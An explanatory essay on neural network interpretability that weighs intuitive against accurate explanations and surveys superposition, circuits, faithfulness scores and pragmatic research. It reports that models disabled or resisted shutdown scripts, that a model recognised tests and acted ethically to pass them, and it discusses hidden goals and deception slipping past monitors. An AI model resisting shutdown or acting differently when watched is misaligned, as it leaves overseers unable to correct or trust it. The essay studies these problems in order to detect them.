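# Intuitive versus accurate explanations in neural network interpretability

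## Intuitive and accurate explanations of a neural network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks. Their developers design the training procedure but not the method that the trained network uses, and they mostly do not know what that method is. Interpretability is the field that tries to discover how trained networks work.

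An explanation of a neural network should be easy to understand and accurate enough that people can use it to predict what the network will do. The explanation that is easiest to understand often gives poor predictions, and researchers then have to decide how much error to accept to keep the explanation simple.

### Neurons, layers, weights and activations

A network consists of many small computing units, which researchers call neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Each neuron holds a number, and the connections between neurons have different strengths, called weights. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) gives the basic rule that a neuron's influence on a neighbour is its number times the weight between them. If the number is 2 and the weight is −0.5, the influence is −1. The neighbour adds up the influences it receives and applies a fixed nonlinear function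 to the sum. A common choice, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), changes negative sums to zero and leaves positive sums unchanged.

Most modern networks arrange their neurons in layers. The first layer receives the input as numbers, each later layer computes from earlier ones, and the last layer produces the output. Training adjusts the weights over many examples, so the weights hold whatever the network has learned. The activations are the numbers the network computes internally for one particular input. Researchers usually treat a layer's activations as a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. A layer of 1,000 neurons gives a list of 1,000 numbers, or equivalently a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Language models also have attention layers, which move information from one word position to another.

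### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and may use, such as the presence of a vertical edge in a picture or of French in a text. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use the same word for the property and for the neuron or pattern that represents it. The two are easy to tell apart in the language example, where the feature is the presence of French and some pattern of activations represents it.

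Interpretability would be much easier if every feature had its own neuron. Early work on image classifiers suggested that some features do, but this one-to-one match does not hold in larger networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a common type of neuron that becomes active for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Labeling it "the city neuron" would be easy to remember but wrong much of the time. Such a network represents each feature as a pattern across many neurons, and each of those neurons also helps represent other features.

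The leading account of why this happens is superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons. When features outnumber neurons, some neurons must help represent more than one feature. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. Each colour has its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. Red is the pattern (1, 0), so the first neuron has activation 1 and the second 0. Green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87). Multiplying each activation by the matching number in a colour's pattern and adding the results gives a reading of how much of that colour is present.

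When only red is present, red reads 1 and the other colours read −0.5 each. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, which makes the result exact. When red and green are present together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and both colours read 0.5, half of what they should. When all three are present, the patterns cancel to (0, 0), so every colour reads 0. The scheme therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which popularised the idea, trained small networks on artificial data, for instance with five features and two dimensions, and found that they store more features than they have dimensions in this way when the features are sparse. The evidence for full-sized networks is less direct, and the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) presents superposition as a hypothesis.

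### Circuits and interventions

Features alone do not explain a network's behaviour. An explanation also requires the mechanism, which is the parts of the network and the causal interactions between them that produce the behaviour. A circuit is a proposed mechanism for one behaviour, made up of a subset of the network's components and connections.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The researchers trained a more readable stand-in for parts of the model, with 30 million features. They traced which features promoted which others on this prompt, and the resulting diagram contained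 both steps.

The diagram described the stand-in, so the researchers then tested the original model with an intervention, deliberately changing its internal activations and observing the output. They suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas step is real, because a model that had only memorised a sentence about Dallas would not be expected to produce the capital of California.

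This does not show that the two steps are the whole mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues also found shortcut reasoning that runs alongside them, and they stress that the diagram is heavily simplified. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

### Two standards for an explanation

An intuitive explanation uses familiar concepts and steps that a person can follow and reason with, such as "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin." An explanation's predictive accuracy is how well it lets people predict what the network will compute or output, including after an intervention. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) treats prediction as part of understanding a network. On its account, someone who understands the mechanism can use that knowledge to predict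 behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another practical goal, such as controlling the network. Almost no existing explanation of a large network comes close to predicting its behaviour on arbitrary inputs.

An explanation can be intuitive without being fully accurate. Suppose a town empties its bins on Tuesdays, except in weeks with a Monday holiday, when it empties them on Wednesday. "Bins go on Tuesday" is easy to remember, and with five Monday holidays a year it is right in 47 weeks out of 52. The full rule is always right, but applying it requires a calendar. Because the short rule fails in every holiday week, it would always be wrong for someone who visited only on holiday weekends.

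Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an explanation of this kind that agrees with a model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and that people who cannot tell when it is wrong cannot trust it. This standard is too strict for the bins example, because the household knows when the holidays fall. With a network, nobody may know which 10% of cases the explanation gets wrong. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) contains a theorem showing that a modest shift in the data towards rare cases that an explanation gets wrong will expose its hidden error, even though the model has not changed.

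### Plausibility, faithfulness and accuracy about outputs

People often confuse three qualities of an explanation. Plausibility is how convincing it is to a person. Faithfulness is how well it matches what the network does internally. Accuracy about outputs is how often it gives the same answers as the network, regardless of how it reaches them.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing plausibility with faithfulness does harm. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. A developer can easily produce such explanations by training a separate text generator on explanations that people wrote. The generator will write convincing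 prose with no guaranteed link to the model's decision.

Testing whether an explanation helps its users does not establish that it is accurate, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with a thought experiment. A system supposedly highlights the words that mattered to a model's answer, but it actually highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever the model is wrong. Users soon do better with the system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers. Yet the highlights carry no information about how the model reached any answer. People also cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model just by reading it, because if they understood the model well enough to do that, they would not need the explanation.

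Accuracy about outputs is a more objective test. If the explanation is itself a small model, a researcher can count how often its decisions match the network's. If it is text, people can try to use it to predict the network's decision on a given input. But even a perfect score doesn't show how the network reaches its decisions. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a cash register, which could add prices in decimal, binary or even Roman numerals. The explanation "It adds the units, carries the ten and then adds the tens" would predict every total correctly, but it would be false if the machine worked in binary.

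A small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) learned modular addition, or clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. According to Sharkey and colleagues, it had learned a strategy based on the Fourier transform, a mathematical technique that breaks things down into waves, and researchers understood the strategy only in retrospect. A person would expect the network to use ordinary addition with carrying, and that explanation predicts the output perfectly on problems the network gets right. Only examining the network's internal computation shows that the explanation is wrong. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic’s Claude Thinks*, a newsletter account of Anthropic's research, reports something similar about Claude's own explanations. When asked how it adds, Claude describes the carrying method taught in school, but its internal computation runs along parallel paths that approximate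 the answer.

Rudin gives an example with more at stake. Many models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data, so a rule that mentions race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. It would still misdescribe what the model computes, and a defendant who read it would wrongly complain that the model uses race.

Inferring that two models share a mechanism because their outputs match requires the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the research they surveyed relied on this assumption, usually without stating it. The cash register is a counterexample. Interventions help because they put the network into states that ordinary inputs may never produce, where a false mechanism has more chances to give a wrong prediction. Even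 so, faithfulness is a matter of degree, because an explanation that is simpler than the network leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task and range of inputs.

### When the two aims conflict

An explanation of a neural network can be both intuitive and accurate. If a mechanism is simple, a correct description of it is simple too. Researchers have to choose between intuitiveness and accuracy only when a simple explanation contains errors that a more complicated one would remove.

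Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off. Her best example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending about equally well. However, her claim, which she makes chiefly for tabular data with meaningful features, is about how well a model predicts the world, not how well an explanation predicts a given network. A simple rule may predict outcomes as well as a network does and still describe the network badly.

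Smolensky identified a condition under which describing a network in familiar concepts loses no accuracy. Suppose that each concept is a pattern of activations, and that every neuron's output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Then the effect of two concepts together is exactly the sum of their separate effects, and the laws for concepts have the same form as the laws for neurons. This no longer holds when neurons apply nonlinear functions. For example, suppose a neuron outputs only the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and two concepts each contribute 0.8 to that input. Either concept alone produces an output of 0, so adding their separate effects predicts 0, but together they produce 0.6. Networks need nonlinear functions for most interesting tasks, so we should expect some error of this kind.

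The worry predates language models by decades. In the 1980s, the established way to model human thinking was to write rules that operate on symbols, each standing for a familiar concept. The rival approach, connectionism, used neural networks. Smolensky proposed that in networks that model intuitive thought, a familiar concept is a pattern over many units, and each unit is part of many patterns. He held that only laws about the units could be complete and precise, and that descriptions in terms of familiar concepts would approximate them, roughly as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

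One of his illustrations was a small network that answered questions about an electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance goes up. It contained a large set of soft constraints, any of which the others could override, and its answers could break Ohm's law when it was given contradictory information. But given a well-posed question and unlimited time, it always reached the answer that Ohm's law requires. An observer who saw only those answers would wrongly conclude that the network contained the law as an explicit rule.

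Smolensky offered all this as a hypothesis and said he was not arguing for its truth. The circuit network was tiny, and its designers had built in its knowledge by hand, so it cannot show how good the approximation is in a network that learned from data. Smolensky also wanted to keep the familiar descriptions. He thought that science should state its laws in language as far as it can, and that an important job of the unit-level theory was to work out where and why the approximate description holds.

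## Deciding what the explanation is for

How accurate an explanation must be depends on its use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a person who wants to steer or monitor a network may need only a rough explanation, while a person who wants a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a precise one. That person must also choose how to measure precision. An explanation could predict 99% of a network's outputs and still miss every dangerous one, so it would score well on overall accuracy but be useless for the guarantee.

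The acceptable difficulty of an explanation depends on who has to use it. A computer can apply a formula with a million terms, but a person can't. What a person finds easy also depends on the concepts they already have.

### Five uses and what they tolerate

Running a network shows how it responds to a particular input, so an explanation adds little there. Explanations help with prediction when there are too many inputs to try, as when a company is deciding whether to release a model to millions of people. The company can tolerate frequent small errors more easily than a rare disastrous one. It can also accept a very complicated explanation if a computer does the predicting.

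An explanation used to find a fault can contain much more error, because the repair shows whether it was right. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in late 2025, contains an example. The team wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while solving maths problems one at a time. Its instructions warned that asking for the next problem would lead to a shutdown before it had finished. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that the model was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

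That explanation fits in a sentence and leaves out everything inside the network, but it was good enough to find a fix. It may not apply to other models. The research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

Changing a network's behaviour can require even less understanding. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what its developers intend, the rate was 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers corrected for this. They recorded the activations for a prompt like "you're in a test" and a prompt like "you are talking to a real user", then subtracted the difference from the model's activations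 as it ran. If the two prompts gave activations of (3, 1) and (1, 1), the difference would be (2, 0), and subtracting it would lower the first neuron's activation by 2. With this technique, called steering, the misalignment rate rose to roughly 8%, although the researchers knew very little about how the model recognised tests. Changing behaviour does still require a way to check that the change had the intended effect and no other.

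Auditing a model for hidden aims involves both finding leads and ruling such aims out, and these jobs place opposite requirements on an explanation. An auditor looking for leads can start from poor explanations, even machine-written English descriptions of activations, because a false lead wastes only the time it takes to check. To declare a model free of hidden aims, the auditor needs an explanation that omits almost nothing, since such an aim might affect the model's behaviour only in rare situations. Specialists do both jobs, so the explanation can be difficult.

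One group of researchers practised the first job by training a hidden goal into a model and asking others, who did not know the goal, to find it. Google DeepMind's team admires this work but notes that the searchers had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the successes amounted to a clever text search.

An explanation needs to be easy to understand for building a theory more than for any other use, because people have to reason with it. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes how astronomers predicted the planets' movements for a thousand years with epicycles, which are circles whose centres move along other circles. The predictions were useful, but they brought nobody closer to the law of gravity. The same article describes a transformer, trained on simulated orbits, that could predict the movements of planets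 but had not discovered the laws behind them. For theory, some error is acceptable if the explanation gives people a principle they can apply to new cases.

### The compression argument

Some researchers doubt that any explanation of a very large network could be both accurate and short enough to hold in mind. Hendrycks and Hiscott make this case in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is at least a billion times smaller. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, developers could probably build a vastly smaller model that does the same thing. They quote neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contains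 a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem ages ago.

Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that researchers can compress a model by keeping its main features, but they object that compression loses the edge cases, the unusual inputs where no simple rule gives the right answer. A lot of a model's complexity exists to handle those inputs, and safety risks often occur there.

The argument is convincing for a whole language model, because such a model has learned a vast number of arbitrary facts, and no short rule will generate the capital of every state. But the size of the file only sets an upper limit on how long a full description needs to be. For example, writing down the small transformer that learned clock arithmetic takes far more numbers than writing down the rule it computes. The argument also has little bearing on explanations of a single behaviour. "Dallas, then Texas, then Austin"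 can be a good account of one answer without covering anything else the model has learned.

The lost edge cases matter little to someone who is fixing one fault and can test the fix, but a great deal to someone who wants to certify a model. Shortness is also not enough by itself, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe, because a zip file is shorter than the original file but no easier to understand.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer that researchers work from the top down, by studying and adjusting patterns of activation across many neurons without tracing each step. They compare this with meteorology, where nobody tracks every molecule. The comparison supports working at a higher level, but it doesn't show that explanations at that level will be short, since weather forecasts come from computer simulations far too large for a forecaster to hold in mind.

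### Explanations as long as a program

A long explanation may still be worth having. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah of Anthropic compared a trained network to a compiled computer program, the form that a machine runs and people can barely read. The weights correspond to the program's instructions and the activations to the contents of its memory. Reverse engineers work out what compiled programs do, including some as large as an operating system, so Olah did not see hundreds of billions of weights as a decisive obstacle. But he warned against expecting a short explanation, because understanding a network should be at least as hard as understanding a large, complicated program.

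He prefers this route because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially. A function of 20 yes-or-no questions has about a million possible inputs, and one of 30 questions has about a billion. Nobody could learn such a function by going through its inputs one at a time. But the instruction "answer yes if more than half of the answers are yes" covers all of them and hardly gets longer as the number of questions grows. A network's weights are also a finite description of what it does on every input, if people can learn to read them.

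Programmers can read a large program because its memory divides into variables that they can understand separately. Olah argues that activations must divide in a similar way, and he acknowledges that this is much harder when neurons help represent several features. The comparison is also weakened by the fact that people write programs, giving the parts purposes that another person can guess, whereas a network comes from training that only rewards the right outputs.

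The evidence on whether networks contain tidy parts is mixed. In *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, Belinkov (2025) reports that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", which is between memorising answers and learning a general method. Encouragingly, he found that a few neurons control the calculation. But an accurate explanation of a bag of heuristics is a list of rules of thumb, and a reader could understand every rule without learning a general principle. Google DeepMind's researchers suspect that networks in general have some legible structure that drives the main behaviour, and a long tail of messier heuristics. If so, a short explanation can describe the legible part well, but each further gain in accuracy will take more and more pages.

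### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Dividing a network into parts helps only if people can understand the parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a network may use concepts that people don't have. People could learn some of them with effort and a good explanation, as researchers did with the Fourier strategy for clock arithmetic. Others might be impossible for people to learn, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts.

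Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts don't matter much. The strong form is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some class. The weak form is that they can understand most of the important behaviour. Both forms assume people have plenty of time, good explanations and aids such as written notes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that either form is true, but they do argue that interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak form is.

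Nobody can test the principle yet, because the definition of the class of intelligences and the measure of "most" are left to later work. If "most" is measured by the share of the variation in a network's behaviour that people can account for, the weak form could be true while the rare and dangerous cases remain incomprehensible.

They model the strong form on the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. They want a theory in which some minds can explain any other mind of the same class. But simulating something is much easier than explaining it. A person with enough time and paper could carry out every multiplication in a language model and get the right output without knowing why it was right.

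### Pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's team once aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely, but by late 2025 it had given that up for what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team starts from a distant goal that matters for safety, such as stopping future models from behaving differently during tests. It then chooses a proxy task, which can be done on today's models and where success would be evidence of progress towards the goal. Its leading example is suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it is being tested.

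They first try the simplest methods on the task, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, steering, and training a small classifier (a probe) to detect a concept in the activations. They develop something more complicated only if these fail.

The team reached this view after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are trained to approximate a network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. The team judged progress by how closely the sum matched the activations and how few features it needed. The scores improved, but nobody could say how a given amount of error would affect anything the team wanted to do.

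Nanda's team learned more by testing predictions. They expected a classifier built on a sparse autoencoder's features to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. Nanda concludes that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but that simpler tools work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. A sparse autoencoder can therefore be useful for exploring a model but the wrong tool for monitoring it, and the team could not have learned this from a score for how well it matches activations.

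A proxy task can also mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector could get a perfect score on a test set and still miss every case of careful deception.

Critics of the pragmatic approach fear that it will crowd out understanding. Studying a network's internals takes a lot of time and resources, and on a proxy task it has to compete with easier methods such as rewriting the prompt. The projects that survive will be those that perform best on the task, whether or not anyone learns from them how the network works. Critics also doubt that people can name the benefits of a fundamental discovery in advance, something Newton and Darwin would have struggled to do.

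The team accepts some of this. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven research to support, but they want part of the field to continue with it. They also reply that a proxy task can test understanding. For example, if a single pattern of activation controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing that pattern should make the model comply. A researcher who confirms this prediction has passed a proxy task and learned something about the mechanism.

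This is a good reply for any explanation that already makes predictions. It is weaker for a new theory that can't make any yet, especially because the team tries to limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks before looking for a task. The Sonnet experiment also gives the critics some support. Subtracting the vector might have removed the model's belief that it was in a test, or it might have introduced misbehaviour that the model would never otherwise show. Google DeepMind's researchers doubt that the second happened, but say anyone using the method has to check for it. What the 8% figure measures is hard to tell without knowing what the vector does inside the model.

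### The case for full reverse engineering

Full reverse engineering still has defenders, and their best argument is that it would reveal a model's hidden aims. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists "ambitious" interpretability, which seeks a complete mechanistic understanding of networks, as one of six current research directions. Barez, Wu and colleagues write that standard safety measures based on behaviour are not robust against a model that deceives its developers, and that guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass the test, but an account of everything the model computes would include the aim it was hiding.

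Barez and colleagues do not claim that researchers are close to such an account, and they say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for these failures. Google DeepMind's team lists several obstacles. Sparse autoencoders leave a substantial error that shows no sign of disappearing, and larger ones keep finding new concepts in the error left by smaller ones. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts compensate, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. Models also increasingly work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so a single pass through the network is only a small part of what needs explaining.

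The team does not rule out that full reverse engineering could succeed, and regards it as one bet among several. But it would help certify a model only once it was nearly complete. Explaining 95% of a network does not give proportional assurance, because the hidden aim could be in the remaining 5%. Partial accounts have plenty of other uses, but the pragmatic approach is also a reasonable choice for those.

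Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more hopeful in April 2025, when he wrote of achieving an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply in their AI Frontiers essay that this comparison supports their own view better, because an MRI scan can show which brain areas are active during a task but can't trace a thought from neuron to neuron.

### Understanding through idealisation

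Neuroscientists have already had to choose between models they understood and models that predicted better. *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2020) discusses devices that read signals from the motor cortex, a brain area that controls movement, and use them to move a cursor or a robotic arm. For nearly three decades researchers relied on a simple method that gives each neuron a preferred direction and adds the directions together, weighting each by how fast its neuron fires. If a neuron whose preferred direction is down fires at a rate of 10 and one whose preferred direction is left fires at 4, the predicted movement is mostly down and a little to the left. It is easy to see that the movement would point further left if the second neuron fired faster.

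The method wrongly assumes that the preferred directions are evenly spread, and it also makes a false assumption about how firing varies with direction. Researchers later trained a recurrent neural network, which has feedback loops, to do the same job. Users reached their targets faster with it than with an improved linear method. But its builders can't say, even roughly, how it relates firing rates to movement.

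The same thing happened in research on vision. Early models of cells in the visual system added up the light falling on different parts of each cell's field of view. They predicted the cells' responses to dots and bars fairly well but failed on photographs. Neural networks can predict the responses to natural scenes. One did so fairly well even after training only on white noise, which looks like television static.

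Chirimuuta concludes that models in this area are intelligible or accurate, but not both. Her test of intelligibility comes from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that scientists find a theory intelligible when they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. The simple models pass this test, unlike the networks. She argues that better reverse engineering would not remove the trade-off, because a network's full equations would contain so many nonlinear terms that a reader could not see what changing one of them would do.

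She limits her conclusion to models of what neurons compute, but expects a similar trade-off wherever a system is highly nonlinear and researchers want to predict it outside controlled conditions. Large language models fit this description. In her cases, however, the network is a model of the brain, whereas interpretability researchers are trying to explain the network itself, and the intuitive explanation takes the place of the simple model.

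Crook and Kästner reply in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* that Chirimuuta conflates how easy a model is to understand with how much understanding it provides. They accept that more accurate models may be harder to understand. But scientists want to understand the brain, and a difficult model may teach them more about the brain than an easy one, once they have interpreted the model and combined it with other evidence.

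The same distinction applies to explanations of networks. A long, difficult explanation could provide more understanding than a catchy one, but that depends on whether people can do the interpretation it requires. Researchers managed to do so for clock arithmetic, but for only a minority of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Chirimuuta must also explain how a model with false assumptions can provide understanding at all. She draws on de Regt and two other philosophers, Angela Potochnik and Catherine Elgin, who all deny that understanding requires a true explanation. De Regt treats understanding as a skill and holds that more truthful descriptions of a complex system are often less useful for exercising it. Potochnik and Elgin emphasise idealisation, which means deliberately describing something as simpler than it is, such as by ignoring air resistance when calculating how a stone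 falls. Elgin calls idealised models "true enough" for certain purposes. Chirimuuta adds that a model copying the brain in every detail would be as hard to understand as the brain.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take the opposite view. They hold that people understand something when they grasp an accurate explanation of it, and that a mechanistic explanation has to refer to things that exist in the network. They accept that an idealised account may provide useful rules of thumb, but they don't count it as mechanistic.

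Someone building a theory can reasonably side with Chirimuuta and put intelligibility first. Researchers on the motor cortex kept using the simple method after experiments showed that its assumptions were false, because it still worked well enough for some purposes. But accuracy should come first for someone who has to declare a model safe, because an easily understood explanation that leaves out a hidden aim is worse than no explanation.

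Idealisation is safer in physics than in interpretability today. Physicists know that they can ignore air resistance for a falling stone but not for a falling feather, and they can calculate the size of the error. Researchers who don't know where a simple explanation of a network fails can't tell whether it is a useful idealisation or a mistake.

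## Scoring how well an explanation predicts the network

To measure how often an explanation is wrong, a researcher first has to turn it into a prediction that could fail. For example, one explanation of how a language model chooses verbs is that it finds the subject of the sentence and picks a verb that agrees with it. This explanation predicts that after "The keys to the cabinet", the model will give "are" a higher probability than "is". A rival explanation, that the model matches the verb to the nearest noun, predicts that "is" will get the higher probability. The prompt "The keys" would be a poor test because both explanations predict "are".

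The explanation also predicts the result of an intervention. If some part of the network represents whether the subject is singular or plural, then replacing that part's activations with those from a sentence with a singular subject should make the model more likely to output "is" than "are".

Researchers should settle the inputs, the measurement and the passing score before they see any results. If someone tries an intervention at thirty places in a network and reports only the one where it worked, the result may be due to chance. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, guards against this by dividing the test questions into three groups: one for building the method, one for fixing choices such as where to intervene, and one for a single final analysis.

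### The guess to beat

A score means little until we know what someone could score without the explanation. Suppose a story predicts a model's answer correctly 95% of the time, but the model gives the same answer to 90% of questions. Someone who always guessed that answer would be right 90% of the time. Guessing leaves 10 percentage points to gain, and the story gains 5 of them, so it closes half the remaining gap:

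(95 − 90) ÷ (100 − 90) = 0.5

If the model gives its most common answer 50% of the time, an explanation that predicts 95% of its answers correctly closes nine-tenths of the gap between always guessing that answer and predicting perfectly. If the model gives its most common answer 90% of the time, an explanation that is right 85% of the time scores −0.5, which is worse than always guessing the most common answer.

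### Fraction of variance explained

Some explanations predict the activations themselves. A sparse autoencoder does this when it rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of features. The usual score compares its errors with those of someone who always guesses the average activation:

variance explained = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared distances from the average)

Suppose a neuron's activations on four inputs are 2, 4, 6 and 8. The average is 5, and guessing 5 every time gives squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 20. An explanation that predicts 3, 3, 7 and 7 is off by 1 each time, so its squared errors add up to 4. It explains 1 − 4/20, or 80%, of the variance. For a whole layer, researchers add up the squared errors over all the neurons.

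This score measures the size of the errors but not their consequences. A feature that barely changes the activations could still determine whether a model refuses a request, and an explanation that missed it would score almost as well as one that included it.

A sparse autoencoder can also reconstruct activations well using the wrong features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) made artificial activations from features they had chosen, so they could check which ones a sparse autoencoder found. Three of the four designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Researchers can't run the same check on a real language model because they don't know its true features.

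### Circuit faithfulness

Someone who proposes a circuit claims that a few parts of the network produce a behaviour. To test this, researchers let only the circuit respond to the input. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) describes a common way to do this with pairs of prompts. "The book on the table" calls for a singular verb and "The books on the table" for a plural one. Researchers measure the probability of singular verbs minus the probability of plural verbs. Then they run the network on the "book" prompt while holding every connection outside the circuit at its value for the "books" prompt.

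faithfulness = (circuit on "book" − network on "books") ÷ (network on "book" − network on "books")

If the full network gives 0.6 for "book" and −0.4 for "books", and the circuit gives 0.4 for "book", the faithfulness is (0.4 + 0.4) ÷ (0.6 + 0.4), or 0.8. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than a network with every connection held fixed, and a score of 1 means it matches the full network. A circuit that overshoots can score above 1, which is also an error.

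Disabling part of a network like this is called ablation. Instead of using activations from another prompt, researchers sometimes set the disabled parts to zero or to their average activation. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size, made by editing reference circuits, and finds that the type of ablation can change how they rank. In some cases, an edited circuit got a higher faithfulness score than the known mechanism, even though it reproduced much less of the model's behaviour on prompts kept back for testing. This happened even when the disabled parts took their activations from other prompts.

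Faithfulness also tests only which parts matter, not what they do. Even if the circuit above scored 0.8, the claim that one of its parts "finds the subject" would still be untested.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

A researcher can test a claim about what one part of a network computes by swapping that part's activations between two inputs. The resulting score is called interchange intervention accuracy. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) traces it to a series of papers by Atticus Geiger and colleagues that began in 2021.

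Imagine a network that adds three numbers. The story is that it adds the first two, stores the result in a certain group of neurons, and then adds the third. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, and copies the activations of those neurons from the second run into the first. If the story is right, the neurons now hold 9 instead of 3, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would mean that the swap had no effect, so the stored sum must be somewhere else. The researcher repeats this with many pairs of inputs:

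interchange intervention accuracy = pairs with the output the story predicts ÷ all pairs tested

If 85 of 100 pairs give the predicted output, the score is 0.85. When an explanation has several internal values, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) counts a pair only if the swap works for every value.

Pairs are much more informative when the explanation predicts that the swap will change the answer. If the network output only whether the total was above 10, many swaps would leave the correct answer unchanged, so neurons unrelated to the sum would pass those tests.

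*Bucketing the Good Apples* points out that an average score also hides where an explanation fails. A score of 0.85 could come from scattered errors or from failure on every input containing a negative number. In the second case, the explanation might still hold for positive numbers, and the researcher could report that.

Even a score of 1 doesn't prove that an explanation is correct. According to *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026), the test checks only the final output, so the steps in between may not match the explanation. Existing methods mostly rely on the researcher to list the parts that matter, without checking that the omitted parts have no influence. The researcher also has to know which activations to swap. A computer can search for the right pattern across many neurons, but a flexible enough search introduces other risks.

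### The simulation score

Many explanations of neurons are short descriptions in English, such as "responds to words about the weather". Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced a way to score them automatically. GPT-4 sees some text along with a neuron's activations and writes a description. A language model that has only the description then predicts the neuron's activation on each token (a word or piece of a word) of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations:

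correlation = (average product of their deviations from their own averages) ÷ (product of their standard deviations)

It is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and around 0 if the two are unrelated.

Most neurons scored poorly. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of the work, neurons in one layer of the model averaged 0.147. When Bills and colleagues searched the same layer for easier-to-describe patterns across many neurons, the average rose to 0.718. Single neurons may therefore have been the wrong thing to describe. But the search was designed to raise this score, so the higher figure isn't independent evidence that the model uses the patterns.

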